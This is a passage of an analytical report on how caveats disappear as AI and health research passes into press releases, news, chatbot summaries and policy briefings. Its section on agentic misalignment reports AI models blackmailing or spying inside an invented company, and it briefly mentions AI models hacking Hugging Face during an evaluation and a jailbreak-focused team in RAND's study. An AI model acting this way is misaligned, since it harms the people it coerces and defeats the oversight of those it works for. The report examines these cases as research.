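Including the intervals would have changed what the Federal Reserve's figures seem to show. They list Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11.98 hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released on the same day, at 5.83, which makes Opus 4.6 look twice as capable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that includes the estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex. Errors tend to push all the models' scores in the same direction, so the ranking is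 somewhat more reliable than the interval suggests, but the factor of two is not.

In January, one of the paper's main authors published a list of misreadings on METR's website (METR, 2026). The list used the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author reports having "no idea" whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

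The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. METR (2026) disclosed that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) calculated that fitting other reasonable curves would cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. The headline 50% figure might therefore have been too high, while the 80% figure, which matters more to a policymaker who wants dependable systems, might have been too low. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

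A steady doubling of AI time horizons may not mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

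### The November 2026 update

METR replaced the chart on 20 November with one that includes longer and more open-ended tasks. The update's title (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains a caveat about strength of evidence, which few titles do. It says that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. The article never gives the success rate for those tasks, and it mentions well down the page that most of the human times are estimates. Its headline does keep the main limit on scope, which is that models still fall short on work requiring judgement. METR asked models to design evaluations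 that its own staff could use, and the staff found none of them good enough, although Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close.

Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) state that the original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, but the figure in the 2025 paper was seven. The four-month figure probably comes from more recent models, which had been improving faster than the long-run trend. A policymaker who compared the newer figure of 3.6 months with four would see little change and miss that the pace had nearly doubled.

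Sceptics also drop caveats. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the main result. This is a good objection to the level of the curve but a weaker one to the trend, because Kwa and colleagues found similar rates of improvement on messy and tidy tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Faisal reports from Naam's analysis that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times longer. This gap bears directly on whether the results generalise. But Naam 
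calculated those multiples by converting scores on another index, which merges many benchmarks, into METR's units, rather than using METR's own measurements of the models. "Wrong" is also too strong, because METR said from the start that real work is messier, as Naam partly concedes in the text.

Better models had largely made the caveats out of date by November 2026 for tasks that a computer can check. If o3's time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 12 hours by then, but models had reached a working week of around 40 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March thought that guess much too conservative. METR's blunt 2025 summary, which predicted "days or weeks" in under five years, was also too cautious about the date.

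The condition about generalising to real work has held up better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Someone who decided in 2025 to prepare for AI agents that write software for days would have been right, but AI cannot yet replace a research department.

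### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, in which an AI model chooses harmful actions much as a disloyal employee might. Researchers gave models some autonomy inside an invented company and obstructed their goals. In the blackmail version, the model could try to prevent an impending event by threatening a person.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of Anthropic's text that include both an alarming result and its main limit. Anthropic found that models from every major provider it tested showed "at least some willingness" to do things such as blackmail and corporate espionage. It added that it knew of no such case in real deployments of its own or anyone else's models.

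The phrase "at least some willingness" would be accurate whether a model blackmailed someone once in a hundred runs or in nearly all of them. Even an exact rate would apply only to the scenario, because the researchers had arranged the obstacle and the opportunity. A forecast would also require knowing how often real users put models in such a position. The experiment could still show that the behaviour is possible and isn't limited to one company's models, which is a useful result for a safety test.

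The blackmail story came up at a House hearing on competition with China. According to an account by Peter Wildeford, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, mentioned a test scenario from an Anthropic paper in which Claude had tried to blackmail the chief engineer. Wildeford doesn't name the paper, and Dunn may have had a different Anthropic test in mind.

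The account mentions the test setting in only two words, a brief caveat for a hearing that the committee's senior Democrat had opened with a clip from *The Matrix* about a "rogue AI army". Omitting Anthropic's statement about real deployments makes the danger look more immediate. The account also mentions only Claude, so a legislator might underestimate the danger by concluding that the problem belongs to one company's product. Dunn could ask about the missing conditions because Jack Clark of Anthropic, who knew them, was a witness, but readers of a one-pager have nobody to ask.

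Anthropic's statement about deployments began with "so far", so a briefing that repeats it needs to give the year. "This only happened in a test" is less reassuring now than it was in 2025, because in July 2026 OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in an incident that began as an evaluation, although they did not blackmail anyone.

### RAND's null result

RAND's study went wrong in the other direction, or at least made it easy for readers to do so. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether large language models would help people plan a biological attack. Teams of experts played malicious nonstate actors. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had a language model. Judges then scored how viable each plan was.

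RAND's abstract, as listed on Policy Commons, states that the "existing generation" of language models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". The qualifiers "existing" and "measurably" are easy to drop, which leaves the claim that AI does not change the risk. The abstract's wording is already broader than the finding, because the judges scored plans, and the risk of an attack also depends on how many people try and whether they can carry out a plan.

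AI CERTs, a training company, reports that plans made with a language model scored on average 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale, with a p-value of 0.64. This means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

A p-value that high doesn't show that the effect is zero. Assuming a normal distribution, the two figures imply a 95% interval from roughly 1.1 points worse to 0.7 points better, so the study is compatible with chatbots either hindering the planners or helping them modestly. To show that any effect is too small to matter, researchers would have to decide how small a gain is harmless and then run enough teams to rule out anything larger. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many teams, and RAND had 15 groups of three.

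Two months later, Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither this study nor another recent one was conclusive and that policymakers should treat both as a guide to further research. Walsh noted that both reports described their own limits.

News coverage was mixed. DailyAI reported that plans made with a language model were "marginally less viable", which is accurate but treats a difference that is probably noise as meaningful. It also called it comforting that no team had produced a workable plan. But it kept the caveat about model version by quoting Mouton's warning that future models might close the gap in knowledge. AI CERTs reported that the study's highest-scoring team focused on jailbreaking, or getting round a model's safeguards. One team's score is weak evidence, but an average can hide the high-scoring teams that would worry a security official.

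An official who remembered only the January result would have been too relaxed, but RAND's preliminary report on the same project could have misled in the opposite direction. According to the abstract copied in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, the researchers had found that AI "can generate concerning text" and left its operational impact to future research. Officials would have been too worried if they remembered the finding about text but forgot that its operational impact was still unstudied.

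A null result about particular models also becomes less useful as models improve. RAND tested models available before January 2024, more than a year before o3. METR's time horizons measure performance on software tasks and don't directly measure ability in biology, but they rose from 110 minutes to around 12 hours between April 2025 and February 2026. An official who says in late 2026 that RAND found no added risk is citing a study of systems that hardly anyone would still choose to use. The simplified version of METR's result became more accurate as models improved, but the same progress removes the grounds for believing the simplified version of RAND's.

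### The seven kinds of caveat in four short texts

For AI tests, caveats about maturity cover how reliable a model is and which generation the researchers tested. Caveats about side effects rarely apply, because test results are measurements rather than proposals.

| Kind of caveat | METR's summary paragraph, 2025 | Faisal's article, 2026 | Wildeford on Dunn's question | RAND's abstract, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
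| Maturity | Absent: no success rate | Implied: a rate only for other data | Absent: no model version | Stated |
| Adversary | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Absent |
| Time and cost | Implied: a date without a range | Not applicable | Not applicable | Absent: no limit on planning time |
| Dependencies | Implied: "extrapolating" | Implied: the trend holds "for now" | Absent | Absent |
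| Scope | Stated for the forecast | Stated | Absent: only Claude | Absent: plans, not attacks |
| Side effects | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Strength of evidence | Absent | Stated | Implied: "test scenario" | Implied: "measurably" |

Faisal's article conveys the strength of the evidence better than METR's own summary, though it had far more space. The RAND column is too harsh on the abstract in one respect, because the abstract includes the condition that matters most to current readers, "existing generation". Naming the models would have made the abstract even more useful, because a reader in 2026 could have seen immediately how old the result is.

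## Studies of press releases, news stories and their readers in other sciences

A few dozen documents about chips and AI models can show how caveats disappear, but not how often. Researchers who study health news have samples large enough to measure how often it happens in their field. They have also altered randomly chosen press releases to see how the news coverage changes, and tested how readers react to caveats.

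### Exaggeration in health press releases

The best-known count of exaggeration in press releases covers all 462 that 20 leading British universities issued on health-related research in 2011. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared each release with the journal paper it described and with any resulting news stories, 668 in total. They counted a release or story as exaggerated only if it went further than the paper. Because papers can contain exaggeration too, the researchers think their figures are probably too low.

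They looked for advice more direct than the paper's, and for claims about people drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations. They also looked for causal claims drawn from correlational research, which observes that two things go together without testing whether one causes the other. They graded these causal claims on a seven-level scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is weaker than "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is the strongest.

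| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Claims about humans from non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The paper's abstract leaves out a condition on the first column of figures. It gives the sample as 462 releases and then reports that 40% of "the press releases" contained exaggerated advice. But Sumner and colleagues measured exaggerated advice only in the 213 cases where the journal article, the release or the news contained any advice. They found 85 exaggerated releases, which is 40% of 213 but 18% of 462. Someone who read only the abstract would think there were about 185.

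They also report odds ratios of 6.5, 20 and 56 for the three rows, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For causal claims, the odds that a story exaggerated were 0.81 ÷ 0.19, or about 4.3, when the release had done so, and 0.18 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.22, when it hadn't. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of roughly 20, but a story was 4.5 times as likely to exaggerate when the release had (0.81 ÷ 0.18). In the last row, where the odds ratio is 56, it was about nine times as likely.

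### Why the match does not prove a cause

These figures are correlations too. A paper might have hinted so strongly at a new treatment that the press officer and the reporter each overstated it independently, or the scientist might have made the same bold claim to both. The release and the story would match in either case, even if the reporter had never read the release. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that several kinds of evidence, including the quotations in their sample, point to press releases as the main source of science news.

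Press officers might exaggerate because they expect more coverage. The study found no statistically significant gain, but it doesn't rule one out. Exaggerated releases got into the news about seven percentage points more often in all three comparisons (59% against 52% for advice, for example), and the confidence intervals include gains of more than 20 points. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), a later study of 534 releases from leading journals, found mixed results. Releases with exaggerated advice got into the news less often (34% against 53%), but those with exaggerated causal claims got in more often (66% against 49%).

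The 2016 study also pooled the releases from universities and journals, and found that only 14% of those about correlational research had a caveat on the causal claim. When the release had one, 46% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when it had none. Cambridge's press release on computing power had a similar caveat, the word "exploratory", which The Next Web left out. At the 46% rate, such a caveat had about an even chance of reaching any given story.

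Caveats were about as common in the news stories as in the press releases. Of the 210 releases that received coverage, 39 (19%) had a caveat, as did 18% of the stories. Reporters dropped about half the caveats in the releases but added roughly as many to stories whose releases had none, perhaps from the paper or an outside expert. So readers of health news saw few caveats mainly because few releases contained any.

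### Altering press releases at random

A randomised trial avoids the problem of correlation, because chance decides which releases get a caveat. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) report one in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine British press offices sent them drafts of 312 press releases shortly before publication. For some drafts, the researchers suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, so a correlational study got "may" or "is linked to". For others, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. One group got both suggestions, and a control group got only a harmless synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse the suggestions.

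The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases in the groups with suggested headlines and 52% in the others, a statistically significant difference. The differences for main claims (62% against 60%) and for statements about cause and effect (15% against 10%) could have been due to chance.

Adams and colleagues also compared stories by what the published release contained, regardless of randomised group. This gave much larger differences. A statement about cause and effect appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one, and in under 1% when it didn't. But this comparison loses the benefit of randomisation, since press offices that accept a caveat may differ from those that refuse it, or may be promoting different kinds of research. The researchers point this out in their abstract, so people who read only the abstract still get the most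 important caveat.

The randomised comparison was weak because the groups ended up too similar. Many press offices had put caveats in their drafts before anyone suggested it, and others rejected the suggestions. Of the releases assigned a statement about cause and effect, 40% had one, compared with 17% of the rest. The difference between the news stories was five points, about 22% of the 23-point difference between the releases. This is close to the 20% from the comparison without randomisation and makes that figure more believable, but can't confirm it because the five-point difference might be due to chance.

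The significant result for headlines is harder to explain. The suggestions raised the share of press releases with well-matched headlines only from 70% to 76%, which seems too small a change to raise the share among news headlines by four points. Nearly all of the effect on news came from the group that got both suggestions. In the group that got only the headline suggestion, 49% of news headlines were well matched, slightly below the control group's 52%. The result deserves little weight until someone replicates it.

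The trial was more reassuring about coverage. Of the releases assigned a caveat, 53% got into the news, compared with 56% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers instead grouped releases by whether they actually contained a caveat, 66% of those with one got into the news, compared with 52% of those without.

Only one story in five kept the caveat, less than half the 46% in the 2016 study, but the two studies counted different things. The trial looked for an explicit statement about whether the research could show cause and effect, which the researchers note is much more explicit than the caveats news stories usually contain. Specific caveats may therefore be easier to lose than general ones. Most of the added sentences were also outside quotation marks, and Adams and colleagues expect that reporters would keep more of them if they were quotes from a scientist.

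Press offices seem to have become more careful over this period. In 2014 and 2015, under 10% of releases about observational research included a caveat on cause and effect, compared with over 30% of the drafts in the trial, before anyone had suggested changes. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report a similar improvement in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*. In the title, they rightly say only that the improvement followed the 2014 study, which is one of several possible causes.

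### When reports become less certain

Studies of health reporting mostly look for claims that get stronger. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) also counted some claims that got weaker. They paired each of about 800 findings from papers in four fields with a news article or tweet reporting it. They then paid people with degrees in the field to judge what causal relation each version claimed, how certain it sounded, and how general and sensational it was.

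| Change from paper to report | News | Tweets | Biology | Computer science | Medicine | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger causal claim | 14.2% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.5% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| More certain | 33.0% | 32.9% | 31.9% | 43.5% | 29.1% | 30.4% |
| More general | 42.5% | 67.4% | 53.5% | 42.9% | 50.2% | 58.8% |
| Less general | 28.5% | 16.5% | 23.2% | 30.4% | 25.6% | 18.7% |
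| More sensational | 39.6% | 50.6% | 43.8% | 39.9% | 40.1% | 49.8% |

The level of certainty changed in 60% of the pairs. It rose in about 33%, so it must have fallen in about 27%, nearly as often. Reports had a clearer tendency to be more general than the paper, especially on Twitter, where two thirds were.

Computer science is the closest of the four fields to research on AI chips, and its findings gained certainty most often, in 43.5% of 168 pairs. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 36% to 51%, which is still above the figures for the other three fields. Computer science findings were broadened less often than findings in the other fields. Reporters may have found it easier to drop a "may" from a technical result than to see what wider group it could apply to.

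All of these percentages are probably too high for ordinary reporting, for two reasons. Wührl and colleagues left out the easiest pairs, in which the report was almost identical to the paper, so their sample contains too few faithful reports. The judges also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on certainty was 0.20, and 0.15 in computer science. Some of the "changes" between paper and report will therefore be differences between raters. The researchers combined the ratings statistically, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When they used software to label a much larger set of reports, they found that the vast majority of news reports gave the causal relation correctly.

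Other studies also suggest that journalists do not simply strip out doubt. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2012) found uncertain wording in 28% of sampled newspaper sentences about genetically modified crops and 20% of sampled sentences from scientific abstracts on the subject. The difference could be due to chance, because each sample had fewer than 80 sentences. According to the journalism institute Poynter, a much larger computer analysis co-written by David Jurgens suggested that journalists may be replacing precise numbers with words like "roughly". Jurgens guessed that reporters may prefer to err on the side of caution.

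But wording such as "roughly", or the "could help" in CNAS's January 2024 press release, makes a claim sound less certain without stating a caveat. It implies one at most, because it specifies no condition.

### Whether caveats put readers off

Writers may leave caveats out because they expect readers to lose interest. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested whether caveats have this effect by giving people short science stories with and without a caveat at the end. General caveats were statements that more research was needed, and specific ones also included a reason, for example that the task in the experiment was quite simple.

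The general caveat lowered readers' ratings of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and the specific one lowered them by about 19. Neither measurably changed how interesting readers found the story, and a separate group found the stories just as easy to understand with caveats. In a later experiment, the story's subject changed interest by about 10 points, while a caveat changed it by less than one.

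Bott and colleagues also tested caveats that made no sense. One began "One caveat to the findings" and went on to describe activity in a part of the brain, which didn't limit the conclusion. Readers still thought the scientists who reported the findings were less confident, by about six points. Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if most readers won't understand it. The result is less encouraging for policymakers, because it suggests that people can respond to the announcement of a caveat without taking in its content, and a legislator needs to know the condition to write it into a bill.

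Editors decide what gets published, so the researchers also asked 29 journalism students, working in a university's mock newsroom, which press releases deserved a story. Caveats had no detectable effect on their choices, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The students sometimes mentioned caveats when rejecting a release, but they wrote far more often about novelty, general appeal and the size of the audience. Experienced editors might choose differently.

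The strongest contrary evidence comes from social media. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, analysed more than two million tweets about research. Tweets that were one standard deviation more uncertain than the user's own average received about 4% fewer shares. Users whose tweets were generally one standard deviation more uncertain than other users' received about 10% fewer shares per tweet.

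In a follow-up experiment, 292 people were less willing to share uncertain messages and trusted them less. However, the experiment compared exaggerated claims with heavily hedged ones, rather than a finding with and without its caveat. One original tweet said that a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of amino acids. In the certain version, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that it "significantly enhances" absorption, and in the uncertain version, a study "suggests" that it "might potentially" do so. Lower trust in the uncertain version may even be the right response if the evidence is weak.

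The two sets of experiments may also disagree because they worded the caveats differently. Bott's team left the main claim unchanged and put the caveat in its own sentence, while Stavrova's weakened the claim itself. If that is the reason, a briefing writer would do better to state the finding plainly and then name its main condition than to add "might" and "potentially" throughout the text. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches directly.

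For *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. They added uncertainty, in words or as a numerical range, to texts that resembled news articles on topics including climate change and immigration. Readers' existing beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts but not how they reacted to the uncertainty, which is relevant to contested subjects such as chip exports. In a review of such research, Stavrova and colleagues describe the loss of trust from communicating uncertainty as small and mostly confined to verbal hedges.

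*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), a larger experiment with 10,519 participants, found that giving a range for a COVID-19 figure may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source. A think tank worried about its reputation therefore has little reason to leave out a range such as "18 months to four years". The Federal Reserve could probably also have included the confidence intervals it omitted from its note on AI time horizons without losing readers' trust.

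None of these experiments measured whether people acted on what they had read, other than by sharing a tweet, which has little in common with voting for a bill.

### Sentences that don't say how many

"Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" doesn't specify whether this is true of all patients, most or some. Linguists call an unquantified statement like this a generic. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each person saw some conclusions as generics, some in the past tense ("reduced") and some with a hedge ("might reduce" or "the study suggests"). Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to use it further.

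People thought that generics applied more widely than past-tense or hedged statements, by about a third of a point. They found past-tense statements slightly more credible than generics, so changing "reduce" to "reduced" narrowed a claim without making it less believable. They found hedged statements less credible than generics, and one participant objected to "might" because a researcher "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

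Psychologists and biomedical researchers read the generics more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.3 and 0.5 points respectively. A scientist who writes "statins reduce" may therefore have a smaller group in mind than the reader does, even though both understand the words correctly. The two chatbots in the study, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated generics as applying more widely than laypeople did, and as much more credible. When asked how best to report a finding, 64% of people chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time. This may help explain why chatbots tend to turn qualified claims into generics when they summarise research.

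People with graduate degrees in the humanities or an unspecified field seemed to read the generics much as laypeople did, though the group was small and the result is tentative. Most legislators and their aides are probably closer to this group than to the psychologists. An aide who reads "location verification works" may think it applies to every chip and every owner, when the engineer who wrote it was thinking of one H100 and a cooperative cloud company. "A team located an H100 to within a certain distance" would be harder to misread.

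### Prototypes that turned into products

Computing researchers have described a kind of distortion that is rare in health news but common in the debate over AI chips. For *Disseminating Research News in HCI*, Smith, Nevarez and Zhu (2020) interviewed 12 researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. All 12 could name a case where they thought the media had misrepresented their work.

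One researcher had mentioned a possible app in a press release only to illustrate a question about whether people would accept one, but international news coverage presented it as a working app. Another researcher's team built a prototype as a research tool and saw reporters turn it into "almost a fully functional product or service". Both moved up several levels on the scale engineers use to rate readiness in a single retelling. CNAS's December 2024 press release made a similar jump by dropping the word "variants".

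The interviews also show how a caveat can disappear in news coverage. One researcher saw 20 or 30 articles follow a single news agency story. The agency had presented something as a possibility, but the follow-up coverage spent "a whole day of news cycle" on a version that wasn't true. Another researcher told a reporter that online terms of service contain few really harmful clauses, but agreed to name the worst. The resulting article listed five horrible things without mentioning that such clauses were few.

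The researchers blamed scientists as well as the press, and one admitted that scientists tend not to explain to journalists how large an effect is. Smith and colleagues advise researchers to wait for mature results before seeking coverage and to separate clearly what motivated a study from what it found. Their study didn't include journalists' views, and 12 people are too few to show how common these problems are.

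One interviewee had met someone employed by a member of Congress to search scientific papers for research to ridicule, in support of cutting its funding. A careful caveat offers little protection against such a reader, and might even give them material to ridicule.

### From measured effects to things not yet built

The link between press releases and news probably holds for AI policy too, since it depends on reporters having little time and a convenient text to work from, and neither is unique to medicine. Only about a tenth of health stories restored caveats that the press release had left out, so news stories probably don't regularly restore the caveats that CNAS left out of its press releases. The Axios article that restored CNAS's point about hardening is an exception.

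The rates of exaggeration are much less likely to carry over. A health claim usually concerns an effect that somebody has measured. If a press officer removes the "may" from "wine may increase cancer risk", the claim still rests on a correlation, and the dispute is about what explains it. Claims about feasibility often concern things that don't exist yet. "Operating licences would stop smugglers if engineers hardened the chips" doesn't describe an observation, and removing the condition turns it into a prediction that the researchers never made. The past tense, which worked so well for Peters's team, can't be used for a mechanism that nobody has built.

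Health researchers also have a simple rule for judging causal claims, which is that an experiment can support one but a correlation usually can't. There is no accepted equivalent for claims about feasibility, though one would be easy to devise. A coder could record whether each text describes a mechanism as an idea, a demonstration, a deployed product or a product that has withstood attack, and count an exaggeration whenever the press release claims a higher level than the report. A few hundred pairs of reports and press releases would be enough to produce a table for AI governance like the one Sumner and colleagues produced for health.

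Coverage is also the wrong measure of success for many of the organisations involved. A university press office wants its research in the newspapers, and the trial suggests that caveats don't prevent that. CAIS Action Fund wants a bill to pass, and a chip company may want it to fail. A caveat that doesn't reduce coverage might still lose a vote, and an advocate who expects that has a reason to leave it out. None of these studies tested the effect of that motive.

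None of these studies recruited legislators or their staff as readers. A direct test would give each aide one of two briefings on the same mechanism, identical except for a sentence on how much development it still needs, and ask whether they would advise funding research or writing a mandate. If that sentence lowered support for a mandate from 50% to 40%, the researchers would need nearly 400 aides for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than ten times as many people as Bott's team had in its mock newsroom, and aides are harder to recruit than students.

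## Experiments with summaries written by language models

An aide with no time to read a hundred-page report no longer depends on its executive summary, because a chatbot can condense the whole report in seconds. This could help, but only if the chatbot keeps any caveats that the executive summary dropped, such as the extra four years for deployment in CNAS's January 2024 report.

### Chatbots in legislatures and ministries

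In the summer of 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment to the annual defence bill, which may also carry the Chip Security Act. The office's summary of the amendment opened with a sentence fragment, a time stamp and the words "Claude responded", because an aide had pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record. Luna replied that most staff use such tools, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). People noticed this summary because it was garbled, and they probably would not have noticed a fluent one that left out a condition.

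Both chambers of Congress let staff use chatbots for official work. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and staff were using about half of them by August 2026. 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* reprints a Senate memo that lists "summarizing information, preparing talking points and briefing material" among Copilot's uses. House rules forbid staff from giving chatbots constituents' data or using them for deepfakes, personnel decisions or the final text of a law, but none of these rules requires staff to compare a summary with the original report.

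It's unclear how many policymakers rely on AI summaries, since the available surveys mostly cover AI use in general. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% of whom said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. *Implementing AI in parliaments* (Inter-Parliamentary Union, 2026) gives preliminary data showing that 88% of parliaments use AI, but that includes tasks such as transcribing debates. In one National Assembly described in the report, 41% of administrative staff used AI tools in 2025. The assembly now requires a person to verify all AI-assisted work, which would catch a missing caveat if the person opened the original.

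The UK Department for Business and Trade (DBT, 2025) found that Copilot reduced the time its staff spent summarising research, and 72% of respondents to its diary study were satisfied with the tool. Satisfaction is weak evidence that the summaries were complete, because someone who hasn't read the original report can't notice that a caveat is missing.

### Three ways to broaden a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 summarised 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 summarised 100 full-length medical articles. The researchers looked for three shifts from a narrower claim to a broader one:

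- Quantified to unquantified. A claim about particular people or a stated number becomes a claim about a whole category. One abstract reported more blood clots with aspirin than with enoxaparin among patients who had a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective" after such operations.
- Past to present tense. An abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them.
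- Description to recommendation. An abstract described its results as supporting a Mediterranean diet for heart patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach.

A text counted as broad if its conclusions had any of these features. Two coders classified the texts, and a third, who didn't know which came from models, recoded 100 of them and largely agreed. The standard was the original text, so a summary that made a broader claim counted as overgeneralising even if that claim was true.

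The table covers the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which were already broad, and shows how many more of the summaries were broad. Some models received only a plain request, while others were also told to work "step by step" or to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | – | – |
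| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

A score near zero can include unfaithful summaries, because broadened and narrowed claims offset each other. On the full set of 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened ten and narrowed 13.

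Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the abstracts and the summaries by any Claude model, and they suggest using Claude to summarise science. That advice is reasonable for Claude 3.5 but less well supported for Claude 3.7, which scored almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5, one of the six models they list as overgeneralising. The p-value was 0.064 for Claude 3.7 and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5. These fall on either side of the usual threshold of 0.05, and neither meets the stricter 0.025 that the researchers set for this analysis. A hundred summaries from each model are too few to distinguish these two models.

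### Chatbots against medical specialists

For the 100 full-length articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which specialists condense new studies for other specialists. Three of the ten models (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) summarised the same articles. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the specialists (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

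As with the odds ratios for health press releases, reading 4.85 as "nearly five times as often" would overstate the difference, because broad generalisations were common in these summaries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 specialist summaries contained a broad generalisation, which is odds of 1. The models' odds would then be 4.85, or about 83 summaries in 100, which is 1.7 times as many. If only one specialist summary in 100 had contained one, the models' figure would be 4.7 in 100, and "nearly five times" would be about right.

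Peters and Chin-Yee write in their abstract that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to generalise broadly. They don't mention there that this comparison covered only three of the ten models and excluded Claude, so an aide who read only the abstract would think the figure applied to all ten.

The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. Their odds of a broad conclusion were about 1.35 times the articles', but given the standard error, the ratio could be roughly 0.8 to 2.4, so the specialists may have broadened claims a little. Still, a specialist condensing a study for colleagues evidently doesn't need to broaden its claims much. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices have more reason to exaggerate. They didn't compare chatbot summaries with press releases, which would be the useful comparison for an aide choosing between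 the two.

### Asking for accuracy

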